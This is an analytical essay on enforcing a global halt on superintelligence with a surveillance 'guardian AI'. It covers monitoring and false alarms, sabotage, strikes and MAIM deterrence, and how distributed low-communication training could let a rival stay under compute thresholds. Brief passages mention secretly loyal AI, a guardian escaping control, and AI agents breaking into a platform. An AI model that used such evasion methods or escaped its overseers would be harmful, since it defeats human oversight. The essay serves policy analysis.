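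*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI makes human sources more important. It says AI will make technical collection cheap but will also fill the information environment with noise and disinformation. It also warns that counterintelligence services could adapt police crime-prediction tools to predict where intelligence officers will operate. A rival government could therefore use cheap AI to catch the guardian's informants while the guardian uses it to look for the rival's project.

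### Payments and messages

Payment records can reveal connections that other records miss. They might link a shell company that bought servers to a warehouse landlord and a contractor who installs cooling equipment. The guardian could use these links to identify the real buyer, even if every chip had passed through a dealer that looked legitimate.

Banks already collect much of this information. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) notes that a bank knows who sold its customer a $9.99 sandwich. The post also reports that since January 2026, the US government has required AI chipmakers to check their customers' identities as a bank would, and to prove that those customers check their own customers' identities. The requirement is part of a policy that lets chipmakers sell certain chips to China.

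A large project has to spend enough money to be noticed. At $35,000 per chip, the price in the California smuggling case, 32,000 H100s cost about $1.1 billion. But 320 cost about $11 million, which is not unusual spending for a medium-sized company. A government can hide even the larger amount in a secret budget. Turchin cites a figure of about $10 billion a year for the US National Security Agency alone, and a state that makes its own chips does not have to pay an outside supplier for them.

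Intercepted messages can reveal plans, which leave no trace in a registry until someone acts on them. The messages might show that a laboratory chief has discussed what to tell inspectors, or that an engineer knows about a second building. Encryption makes interception hard, but according to the CIA article, AI may weaken the security of electronic communications. Rivals who expect that would meet in person and keep their computers off the internet. The guardian would then need microphones and cameras where they meet, and the two most detailed surveillance designs propose similar monitoring.

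### Bostrom's panopticon and Turchin's AI Police

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) considers what civilization would have to do if someone discovered an easy way to cause mass destruction. He describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a human "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. People may take off the tag only in places with enough other sensors. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until an investigation needs them.

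The guardian would not have to break any codes, because the cameras would show everything people type and everything on their screens. Bostrom calculates that watching the whole world would take less than 1 percent of global economic output if the system cost $140 per person per year. For about 8.2 billion people, that is roughly $1.1 trillion a year. He describes what would be necessary in some situations and does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

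Turchin's AI Police starts from a list of suspects, the people and research centers able to do dangerous work, and looks for early warning signs among them. His example is Palantir, whose software picked out potential criminals in New Orleans from their activity on social networks so that police could watch them more closely.

Bostrom's design needs billions of new sensors, while Turchin's could begin with the data that governments and companies already hold. Turchin's analysis is harder, though, because it has to predict. Police software can learn from thousands of past crimes, but there is no record of past secret superintelligence projects from which to learn the warning signs. For responding to threats, Bostrom assumes officers within reach of everyone and a world order strong enough to make every state take part, while Turchin assumes that a single power has already taken over the world.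 Turchin also worries that nobody would watch the people in charge of the system, and suggests a decentralized network or general transparency instead.

AI has made the analysis much cheaper since both men wrote. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the price of running AI models falls by about 98 percent a year. Suppose that everything a person says, hears and types comes to 100,000 tokens a day (a token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word), and that a model reads a million tokens for $1. Reading all of this for 30,000 experts would then cost about $1.1 million a year. For all of humanity it would cost about $300 billion, or $37 per person, and another year of falling prices would bring the cost per person below $1. Video takes more computing, but the cost of analysis no longer looks like the main obstacle to Bostrom's design. The cost of sensors, and of people or robots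 to investigate in person, has not fallen nearly as fast.

### Twenty-seven true alarms and 300 false ones

Suppose a guardian monitors 30,000 experts, of whom 30 work for a covert project. Its test catches 90 percent of those 30 and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The test therefore flags 27 guilty people and about 300 innocent ones, so only about one flagged person in twelve is guilty. The table shows results for the same test in larger and smaller groups, each with 30 guilty people.

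| People monitored | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms per guilty person found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 (staff of top AI companies) | 27 | 50 | 3 |
| 30,000 | 27 | 300 | 12 |
| 70,000 (conference attendees) | 27 | 700 | 27 |
| 10 million (basic AI knowledge) | 27 | 100,000 | 3,700 |
| 8.2 billion (everyone) | 27 | 82 million | 3 million |

A short list keeps false alarms manageable but makes it easy for a rival to recruit people not on it. If the guardian repeats the test monthly and its errors are independent each time, about 70 percent of innocent experts will come under suspicion at least once within ten years.

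Investigators then have to look into 327 people. If each case takes one investigator two weeks, finishing within a month requires about 150 investigators. The draft treaty allows at most 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country, so if every alarm involved a different workplace in the same country, inspecting them all would take 16 years. China and the United States could also each veto any inspection on their own territory.

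Many copies of a guardian AI could do the paperwork for all 327 cases in an afternoon. The hard part is judging explanations. An expert may have stopped publishing because of illness, a new baby, or secret but legal work for a defense ministry, and a competent covert project would give its staff the same excuses. A guardian of limited intelligence should look for facts it can check, such as whether the clinic has a record of the patient or whether the employer has a working office, rather than try to outwit a good liar. But checking often requires access to other people's records, so each suspect brings several innocent people under surveillance as well.

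The guardian can cut the number of cases sharply because it only has to find the project, not everyone who works for it. A stricter test that caught each guilty person only 10 percent of the time would still have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one of the 30. If it wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, it would produce about three true alarms and three false ones. This would use the guardian's time much better, provided that the 30 make their mistakes independently. If their chief has drilled them in the same cover story, a test that misses one will probably miss the rest.

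Detecting a threat does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. In February 2026 a gunman killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned his ChatGPT account months earlier over posts about gun violence, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, according to Astral Codex Ten. The company's leaders decided the threat was not credible enough. A guardian can lower the threshold for acting, but then it acts against more innocent people. Bostrom mentions that states might try the extreme measure of locking up anyone with more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. Under that rule, a guardian could detain all 327 experts, since each has about an 8 percent chance of being guilty.

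### The objection from tyranny

A system that can find thirty conspirators among 30,000 experts can also find journalists' sources and opposition organizers. Bostrom acknowledges that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A world government that adopted a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would show people a better way to live, so the mistake could become permanent. Building the system in advance but leaving it switched off only partly helps, because it creates what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". Turchin adds that officials might run the system for private profit, and its main purpose would then become its own survival.

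An AI guardian makes this worse in one respect, because it could do most of the work that earlier police states needed thousands of officers and informers to do. Some of those people leaked secrets or refused orders. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, lists AI systems loyal to an individual leader and secretly loyal AI systems among the main risks. A guardian that served one person would be an extreme example of either.

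Bostrom suggests a safeguard he calls structured transparency. The system would operate only if several independent parties agreed, and each official would see only the information needed for a given decision. He thinks there may be no fundamental technical barrier to this, but leaves open how likely it is in practice. Requiring several parties to agree would make a coup harder, but each added approval would also make it slower to find and stop a project, and a party with its own secret project could refuse.

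Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but they expect unchecked development to concentrate power far more. In their view, a private company would probably build the first superintelligence with little public oversight. If the company could control it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give the world time to set up better institutions first.

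This is a strong reply for their treaty, which divides authority between rival governments and is supposed to end once superintelligence is safe to build. It is a much weaker defense of a guardian AI, because a guardian with worldwide surveillance might also be controlled by between one and ten people, or by nobody if it escaped their control. The comparison also assumes that superintelligence is otherwise coming soon. If it is decades away, people would live under surveillance all that time to prevent something that nobody was about to build.

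### Whether chip controls spare everyone else

Astral Codex Ten argues instead that controlling chips makes mass surveillance unnecessary. Plan A's rules apply to chip factories, their customers and data centers. The post compares them to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, under which manufacturers and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections. An H100 costs about $40,000, so no ordinary phone or laptop contains anything like it. Plan A estimates that a rival would have to link 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, which nobody could do secretly.

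For now this is mostly right. A guardian that watched a few thousand experts and a few hundred companies could leave nearly everyone else alone. The comparison with medicines is a little less reassuring than it sounds, because the rules on medicines do create records about ordinary patients. Pharmacies enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult.

The argument gets weaker as ordinary computers improve. Plan A would consider limits on consumer hardware if production were on course to reach about twice today's level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Sales might be capped, or manufacturers might have to redesign the chips so that they cannot train AI. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that graphics and AI use the same kind of mathematics, so a chip that allowed one and blocked the other would have to monitor its owner. Others replied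 that AI chips are already so specialized that manufacturers could leave out the features that make large training runs practical. If the second group is right, the limits would need no surveillance, but they would work only while training depended on those features.

A fall in the computing power needed for a dangerous model would be harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues report that the FLOP needed for a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued, a guardian that can ignore a cluster of 32,000 H100-equivalents today could ignore only about 15 after seven years. The share of the world's phones and computers needed to match the capability of a run of today's size would fall from 5–10 percent to 0.02–0.04 percent after five years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try.

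They would ban research that makes training cheaper, and Plan A also restricts it heavily. Such a ban works only if somebody watches the researchers, so chip controls can spare the general public from surveillance only as long as the surveillance of researchers succeeds. If it fails and cheaper training methods spread, the guardian has to look for the thirty conspirators among everyone who owns a computer. The test in the example would then raise ten million false alarms for each billion owners.

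## Stopping a project after it is found

A guardian AI that has found a rival project still has to stop it before it finishes. If a dangerous model needs 10^26 FLOP, as in the earlier examples, the breakout time is about 290 days with 10,000 H100s and about 29 days with 100,000. The guardian has all of that time only if it discovers the project on the first day. If the rival has already completed a share s of the training run, the build-time formula becomes

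time left = (1 − s) × F / (n × r × u)

| Share completed at discovery | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 290 days | 29 days |
| 50 percent | 145 days | 14 days |
| 90 percent | 29 days | 3 days |
| 99 percent | 3 days | 7 hours |

Suppose the guardian needs two weeks to stop a project and is equally likely to discover it at any point in the training run. It will stop the project before the run finishes in about 95 percent of cases if the project uses 10,000 H100s, but in only about half of cases if it uses 100,000.

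Two weeks would be fast by historical standards. Israel bombed Syria's reactor at Al Kibar about five months after showing the Americans photographs taken inside it. In five months, 100,000 H100s could complete about five runs of 10^26 FLOP.

A rival whose chips are shut down can resume training elsewhere if it has kept a copy of its latest checkpoint at another site. If the guardian shut down a site with 100,000 H100s when its run was 90 percent complete, the rival could load the checkpoint at a second site with 10,000 H100s and finish in 29 days. The guardian therefore has to seize or destroy the checkpoints too, or be sure that the rival has no other chips.

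Breakout is fastest for a government that openly takes over declared data centers. Chinese companies owned just over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If China expelled the inspectors and managed to use all of these chips for one run, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about three days. Few decision-making processes are that quick, so the guardian would need to have a way to stop declared chips in place beforehand.

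### Ways of stopping a project

The table lists the main options, roughly in order of force.

| Method | Time to take effect | Who has to act | What the guardian needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing chips and service | Months to years | Manufacturers and their governments | Authority |
| Withholding chip licenses | Days to weeks | Nobody, if the chips enforce them | Authority and secure chips |
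| Cutting power | Minutes, or longer if the site has generators | Utilities, fuel suppliers, police | Authority at the site |
| Sanctions | Years | Many governments and banks | Authority |
| Sabotage | Months to prepare, then hours or days | Hackers, agents or the guardian | Intelligence and access |
| Physical attack | Hours or days after the decision | Armed forces or robots | Force |

Governments can cut off chip supplies quickly. The Commerce Department announced its November 2026 limits on remote computing only three days before they took effect, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. But a cutoff works only against a project that is still buying, because installed chips keep working. Even if a cluster lost 10 percent of its chips a year to faults and could get no spares, it would lose less than 1 percent of them during a 29-day run.

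The target can also retaliate or find other suppliers. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the November limits. At the time, China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that suspension was about to expire. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it wanted to build its own industry, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

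Expiring licenses are the only option that works without anyone deciding to use force or traveling to the site. They would also have the best chance against an open breakout, but only on chips designed to enforce them, which today's data centers don't have.

A data center that loses its grid connection can switch to diesel generators, but a site with 100,000 H100s would then burn nearly a million liters of fuel a day, or about 27 tanker truckloads. A 29-day run would take almost 800 truckloads. Police could easily block a convoy of that size if the local government supported the guardian.

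Sanctions work slowly. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear program in December 2006, and Iran did not agree to strict limits on enrichment until July 2015. Scher and colleagues would use sanctions mainly on countries that still refuse to join their treaty after being offered security and access to AI infrastructure. They estimate that if the United States and China stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Sanctions might persuade that country to stop in that time, but they could not interrupt a training run that takes a month.

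A capability cap would hurt the guardian most in sabotage. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* lists cyberattacks on training runs as the mildest form of sabotage, followed by covert damage to cables and power connections, and then assassinations of researchers. Hackers usually need months to get into a well-defended network, and they cannot start on a hidden site until someone has found it. They also have to outwit the defenders. AI systems can already break into networks, as nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models did to the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. But a rival project would defend itself with its own AI, which might be better than the guardian. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible. If cyberattacks failed too, governments would have only missiles left to threaten each other with, a situation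 the paper describes as dangerously unstable.

A physical attack takes little intelligence once the guardian knows the address. Destroying the power transformers or cooling equipment can shut down a whole cluster without hitting every chip. But the chips and checkpoints may survive, and the rival can move them.

Armed forces would probably have to carry out the attack, and people would have to order it. Bessent said in November 2026 that President Trump and China's President Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. A guardian that launched strikes on its own would violate that understanding. Human approval makes a mistaken attack less likely, but it lengthens the time needed to stop a project. A week of deliberation would use up about a quarter of a 29-day breakout.

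### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Governments might stop each other's projects without a guardian. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no great power would let another build a superintelligence, because the winner could dominate everyone else and a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten everyone. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project, by covertly degrading its training runs or, as a last resort, by destroying its data centers, so neither would try to build one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and they think it already partly exists.

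The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other would retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM instead relies on preemption. A state disrupts the project before it succeeds and does not need to prove who is responsible for anything. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until governments can move to a system with better verification.

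Delaney breaks the argument into three steps and assigns each a probability, assuming the United States leads. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, and a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. He gives another 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three steps hold. These are one analyst's judgments, but they suggest that MAIM depends on several uncertain steps.

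Critics doubt that a government could tell how close its rival was. Spies may learn what a laboratory is doing but be unable to predict what the resulting system could do, and a sudden breakthrough might surprise everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They propose improving visibility through verification, such as checks on the location of chips and AI-assisted inspections.

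People also disagree about what would trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line, and AI development has nothing similar. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the treaty, argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that a deterrer has to communicate a clear red line and credibly threaten to punish whoever crosses it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at the point where AI systems do AI research without human help. Abecassis objects that superintelligence might follow within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it months to years later, and that ambiguous threats can also deter. For example, nobody knows exactly what cyberattack would provoke an American nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

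A guardian AI with a chip registry would have a much clearer threshold for stopping a project. It could act on any undeclared cluster above a fixed size, without having to judge how intelligent the rival's system was. However, that size would have to be based on a guess about how much computing a dangerous model needs, and the guess could be wrong.

Some critics also think the threat is too weak. They argue that a government loses its project whether it gives it up or loses it to an attack, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it fails to deter, because the rival has to spend money on protecting its data centers, may choose less dangerous methods to avoid an attack, and reveals its intentions if it ignores repeated warnings.

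The most serious objection is that attacks escalate. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to agree on a ladder of responses that starts with mild ones, so that an early cyberattack serves as a warning. Delaney suggests building data centers far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. These measures would probably reduce the danger of a misunderstanding, but they would help much less if both governments understood each other and neither would back down.

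### How likely must failure be to deter a rival?

The dispute over weak threats can be put in numbers. Let d be the chance that the guardian finds a project and stops it in time, L the rival's loss if that happens, and G its gain if it succeeds. A rival that weighs these rationally will not cheat if its expected loss is at least as large as its expected gain:

d × L ≥ (1 − d) × G, or d ≥ G / (G + L)

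If the prize is worth nine times the loss, d must be at least 9 / (9 + 1), or 90 percent. The last column below shows how often, on average, the guardian would have to discover projects if each took 12 months and the guardian always stopped those it found in time.

| Prize compared with loss (G / L) | Lowest d that deters | Discoveries needed per project per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 percent | 0.06 |
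| 9 | 90 percent | 0.19 |
| 99 | 99 percent | 0.38 |
| 999 | 99.9 percent | 0.58 |

As the prize becomes decisive, deterrence requires near-perfect prevention, and the guardian benefits little from the threat itself. Even the 0.19 needed for a ninefold prize is more than ten times the rate at which the four secret nuclear sites in the earlier section came to light. The guardian must also stop the projects it finds. If it found 95 percent of projects and stopped 95 percent of those in time, its d would be about 90 percent.

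Harsher penalties reduce d, the chance of failure a rival must expect before it is deterred. If the loss grew tenfold while the prize stayed the same, the required d would fall from 90 percent to 47 percent. But if the rival risks only its hardware, the loss is small. A cluster of 32,000 H100s costs about $1.1 billion, so a rival that valued a dangerous AI at $100 billion would have to expect failure about 99 percent of the time to be deterred.

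The formula assumes that a rival that obeys the rules loses nothing. A government might instead believe that if it holds back, someone else will build a superintelligence and dominate it. Call the expected cost of that belief A. The condition then becomes

d ≥ (G + A) / (G + L)

With a prize of 9, a loss of 1 and an A of 0.5, d must reach 95 percent to deter a government. If A exceeds L, even certain failure would not deter it, because obeying looks worse than being caught. Reassurance can therefore be as useful as punishment. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly suggests that the United States might avoid a preventive attack just by making its adversaries more confident that it would not trample them. A guardian could lower A for everyone by stopping all projects equally, but only if governments believed that it would.

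### What attacks on nuclear programs achieved

Governments have attacked nuclear programs several times, with mixed results. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating, but Iraq then started a larger, secret enrichment program that did not depend on a single building. Inspectors discovered it only in 1991. Historians disagree about whether Iraq would have pursued a bomb as seriously without the attack.

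Stuxnet, a computer program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Natanz spin at damaging speeds while showing the operators normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges there in 2009 and 2010. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and Iran replaced the broken machines within months and kept expanding. Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years. Similar sabotage might work well against a training run, because a slightly corrupted model could waste months of computing before anyone noticed. It would work best the first time, since every other project would then look for it.

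In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed several leading scientists, and the United States dropped its largest conventional bombs on the underground plant at Fordow. Trump said the attacks had obliterated the sites. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. The attacks destroyed much of what the International Atomic Energy Agency had been monitoring. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium.

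Stopping one project is a serious problem for a guardian if doing so makes the next one harder to find. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American preemption in Iran. Less than six months later, the United States was attacking Iran again. In November 2026, Trump was still telling Xi that Iran must not get a nuclear weapon, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

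The attack on Al Kibar had a better outcome, because Syria never rebuilt the reactor. Syria had depended on North Korean help and had no large industry of its own, whereas Iran made its own centrifuges. A rival that could not replace its AI chips would be in a position similar to Syria's, so an attack would do more lasting damage if the guardian also controlled the chip supply.

### Governments with nuclear weapons

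None of those attacks targeted a country that had nuclear weapons at the time. In 1994 the American government prepared plans to bomb North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon but chose to negotiate, partly because a war could have devastated Seoul. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006, which made an attack even riskier.

A guardian could not count on disarming a nuclear power first. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to do this, because governments can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attack that missed only a few dozen warheads would still invite catastrophic retaliation. A guardian with limited intelligence would be even less likely to succeed.

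A control regime could try to keep a nuclear power's chip stock so small that a breakout would take a long time. For a training run of 10^26 FLOP to take at least 90 days, China's entire stock would have to stay below about 32,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 3 percent of what its companies owned at the end of 2025. China would have to agree to such a limit, and so would the United States, which has many times more chips. Enforcement against nuclear powers therefore depends mostly on their continued consent, as it does in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose.

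Governments might also try to stop the guardian itself. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an American promise to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. An American guardian that controlled the world's chips and could order attacks would frighten Russia for the same reason, and if MAIM works as they describe, other powers would try to sabotage the guardian before it was ready. Capping the guardian's capabilities might make it less frightening if outsiders could verify the cap.

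### Attacks on the guardian's own data centers

The guardian would run on the same kind of hardware it polices, in buildings that are just as easy to find. On March 1, 2026, Iran responded to Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against it, with drone strikes that damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The strikes also interrupted power to the buildings, and water from the fire suppression systems did further damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Bahrain site was a target because it supported American military and intelligence work, and a guardian's data centers would be a far more obvious target.

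Owners can reinforce buildings, put them underground, jam drones or install air defenses. Brookings warns that these measures are expensive and might not withstand repeated attacks by swarms of cheap drones, or attacks on the power supply. It adds that no agreement with a host country can guarantee a site's physical safety. A guardian that kept its main sites in countries with strong air defenses would be safer, but would also look more like those countries' property.

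A rival with 100,000 H100s would need to keep the guardian from monitoring or acting for about a month, rather than destroy it permanently. It could shorten the necessary outage by starting its training run secretly and attacking only when it expected to be caught.

A guardian AI can easily divide its monitoring among many separate copies, which makes it harder to disable than a single large training cluster. If it ran complete copies at 20 sites, and any five could do the urgent work, an attacker would have to disable 16. But a thief could steal the guardian's weights by breaking into only one. Hiding the sites would protect them from both attackers and thieves, but it would be hard to reconcile with a rule that nobody else may have a hidden data center.

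### Where the American-Chinese talks stand

The United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, have begun to talk about AI, but not about enforcement. After a summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into the other country's computer systems. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on when to notify each other.

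The United States and China have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The next round of talks was scheduled for November 27, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. A working channel could still help with enforcement, because a government that could ask about a suspicious site within hours would be less likely to bomb the wrong one.

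The understanding on human control of military AI is also weak. No written statement from the November summit included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship allows. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which would rule out a treaty body that could refuse chips to American companies, and certainly an AI with that power.

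## Training spread over many small sites

A rival that cannot hide one large data center could divide its chips among many small ones and have them train a single model together. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents undeclared because one such cluster would need about two years at full speed to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. At the 40 percent of full speed used in the earlier examples, it would need about five years. This reasoning holds only if each cluster trains alone.

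### Why the chips are normally in one place

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the chips divide a batch of data among themselves, and each works out how the model's weights should change to fit its share. The result, called a gradient, contains one number for every weight. The chips have to average their gradients before any of them can begin the next step, so every step moves an amount of data as large as the model itself:

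time per exchange = 2 × W × b / s

One exchange takes 2Wb/s seconds, where W is the number of weights, b is the number of bits per weight, and s is the network speed in bits per second. The factor of 2 covers sending a gradient and receiving the average. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies this to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. With 32-bit numbers and a home upload speed of 60 million bits per second, one exchange would take about eight days. The training had about 235,000 steps, so with one exchange per step it would take about 5,000 years over home connections. Links inside a data center carry 400 billion bits per second or more.

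### Training apart and averaging later

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which lets sites train separately most of the time. One round works like this:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for H steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates the difference between its old weights and its new ones.
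4. It compresses this difference and sends it to the other sites.
5. Every site averages the differences and applies the average to the old weights. All the copies are identical again, and the next round begins.

Covenant-72B, the largest completed public run of this type, cut total traffic about 4,400-fold. Its sites sent their changes every 30 steps instead of every step. They sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded to 2 bits, which shrank each message 146-fold, from about 290 GB to 2 GB. Each site added whatever it left out to its changes in the next round.

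In small runs, the method reduces model quality little, if at all. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports that DiLoCo beat standard training in tests on models with 4 and 10 billion weights, while cutting communication more than a hundredfold.

### The largest runs so far

Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, finished training in early 2026. At least 70 participants contributed over the internet, and anyone with suitable chips could join (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). No more than 20 sites contributed to any round, and each had at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Eight B200s are about as fast as 18 H100s, so every site would have been at least slightly over the draft treaty's limit. In each round, the sites computed for 20 minutes and exchanged data for 70 seconds, so the chips were busy 94.5 percent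 of the time.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centers on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent. Covenant-72B did worse on several other tests, and the comparison does not control for differences in the training data. Llama 2 also dates from 2023. In *ImportAI 449*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) says people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it a bit old-fashioned now.

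Some projects claim bigger models but have trained them far less. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes a company's model with 100 billion weights, split among single chips so that no chip held all of it. The company stopped training after two days to save money, when the model had processed only 1.1 billion tokens. This took about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, some 700 times less than the 4.8 × 10^23 used to train Covenant-72B.

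Covenant-72B used roughly a thousandth of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a leading model from 2025. Internet training projects have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI does not expect them to catch up this decade, because they would struggle to gather enough chips. It bases this on two earlier networks, from which it infers that internet runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The equipment in the Bitcoin network is worth about $30 billion, which would buy enough AI chips for a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

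Such runs could become large enough to worry a guardian even if they never catch up. A network as powerful as Folding@home could exceed the treaty's 10^24 limit 20 times over. The forecast also depends on how many chips people would contribute to an open project, but a government with its own stock of unregistered chips would not need contributors.

### Rahman's simulation

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, looks at the problem from the regulator's side. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulates a developer who keeps every site within 16 H100-equivalents, uses connections of 100 million bits per second and trains for up to two years. The main result is an efficiency factor η (eta), the share of the sites' computation that would count if the developer had done it all in one place:

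η = η_H × η_c × η_r

The first factor, η_H, accounts for the 2 to 10 percent loss from letting sites train for H steps between exchanges. The second, η_c, accounts for a loss of about 1 percent from compression. Most of the loss comes from averaging copies that have learned from different data, and the factor for this, η_r, ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15.

Training is a little like walking downhill toward the lowest point of a landscape. Two copies of a model may go down neighboring valleys, and averaging them may give a point on the hill between the valleys. As the number of copies grows, more of their work cancels out in the average. This effect is smaller for larger models.

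| FLOP | Sites | η | Useful work, in sites | Hardware cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.6 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 0.37 | 13 | $31 million |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 101 | 0.26 | 26 | $91 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1) | 625 | 0.15 | 95 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | not comparable | not comparable | $3.8 billion |

In the last row, two sites share each copy of the model, so its efficiency factor means something different. The round figures are legal or proposed thresholds. The draft treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP, the European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations above 10^25, and California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety information above 10^26.

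A developer could therefore break the treaty's limit for the price of a house in an expensive city. A run of 10^26 would cost over 120 times as much as one of 10^25, and the resulting model would be worse than its total computation suggests. Each site has to hold a copy of the model in the memory of a few chips, so the model has to be small, and the developer would train it far longer than its size justifies. Rahman estimates that the model would be only as good as one from a well-designed run of about 2 × 10^25 at one site.

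Spreading out the chips also slows a project down. With η included, the build-time formula becomes

time to build = F / (n × r × u × η)

In the earlier examples, 10,000 H100s at one site needed 290 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. If the rival divided the chips among 625 sites of 16 each, with η at 0.15, the same training would take about 1,900 days, or more than five years.

The simulation is least reliable for large numbers of sites. Rahman fitted its efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and models of at most 16 billion weights, then extrapolated to up to 250 times as many copies. The 10^24 result is well supported because it needs only two copies. The 10^25 result needs 34, somewhat more than the 20 used for Covenant-72B. The 10^26 result needs more than 2,000, and Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty at that scale.

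Epoch AI's simpler rule, based on the same research, is that going from one copy to eight wastes a third of the computation. Repeating that loss for every further eightfold increase gives an η of about 0.5 at 34 sites, compared with 0.37 in the simulation. This supports Rahman's description of his extrapolations as generally pessimistic about what the evader can achieve. However, some of his other assumptions favor the evader, such as ample fresh training data and sites that always report on time.

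### Why the limit is so low

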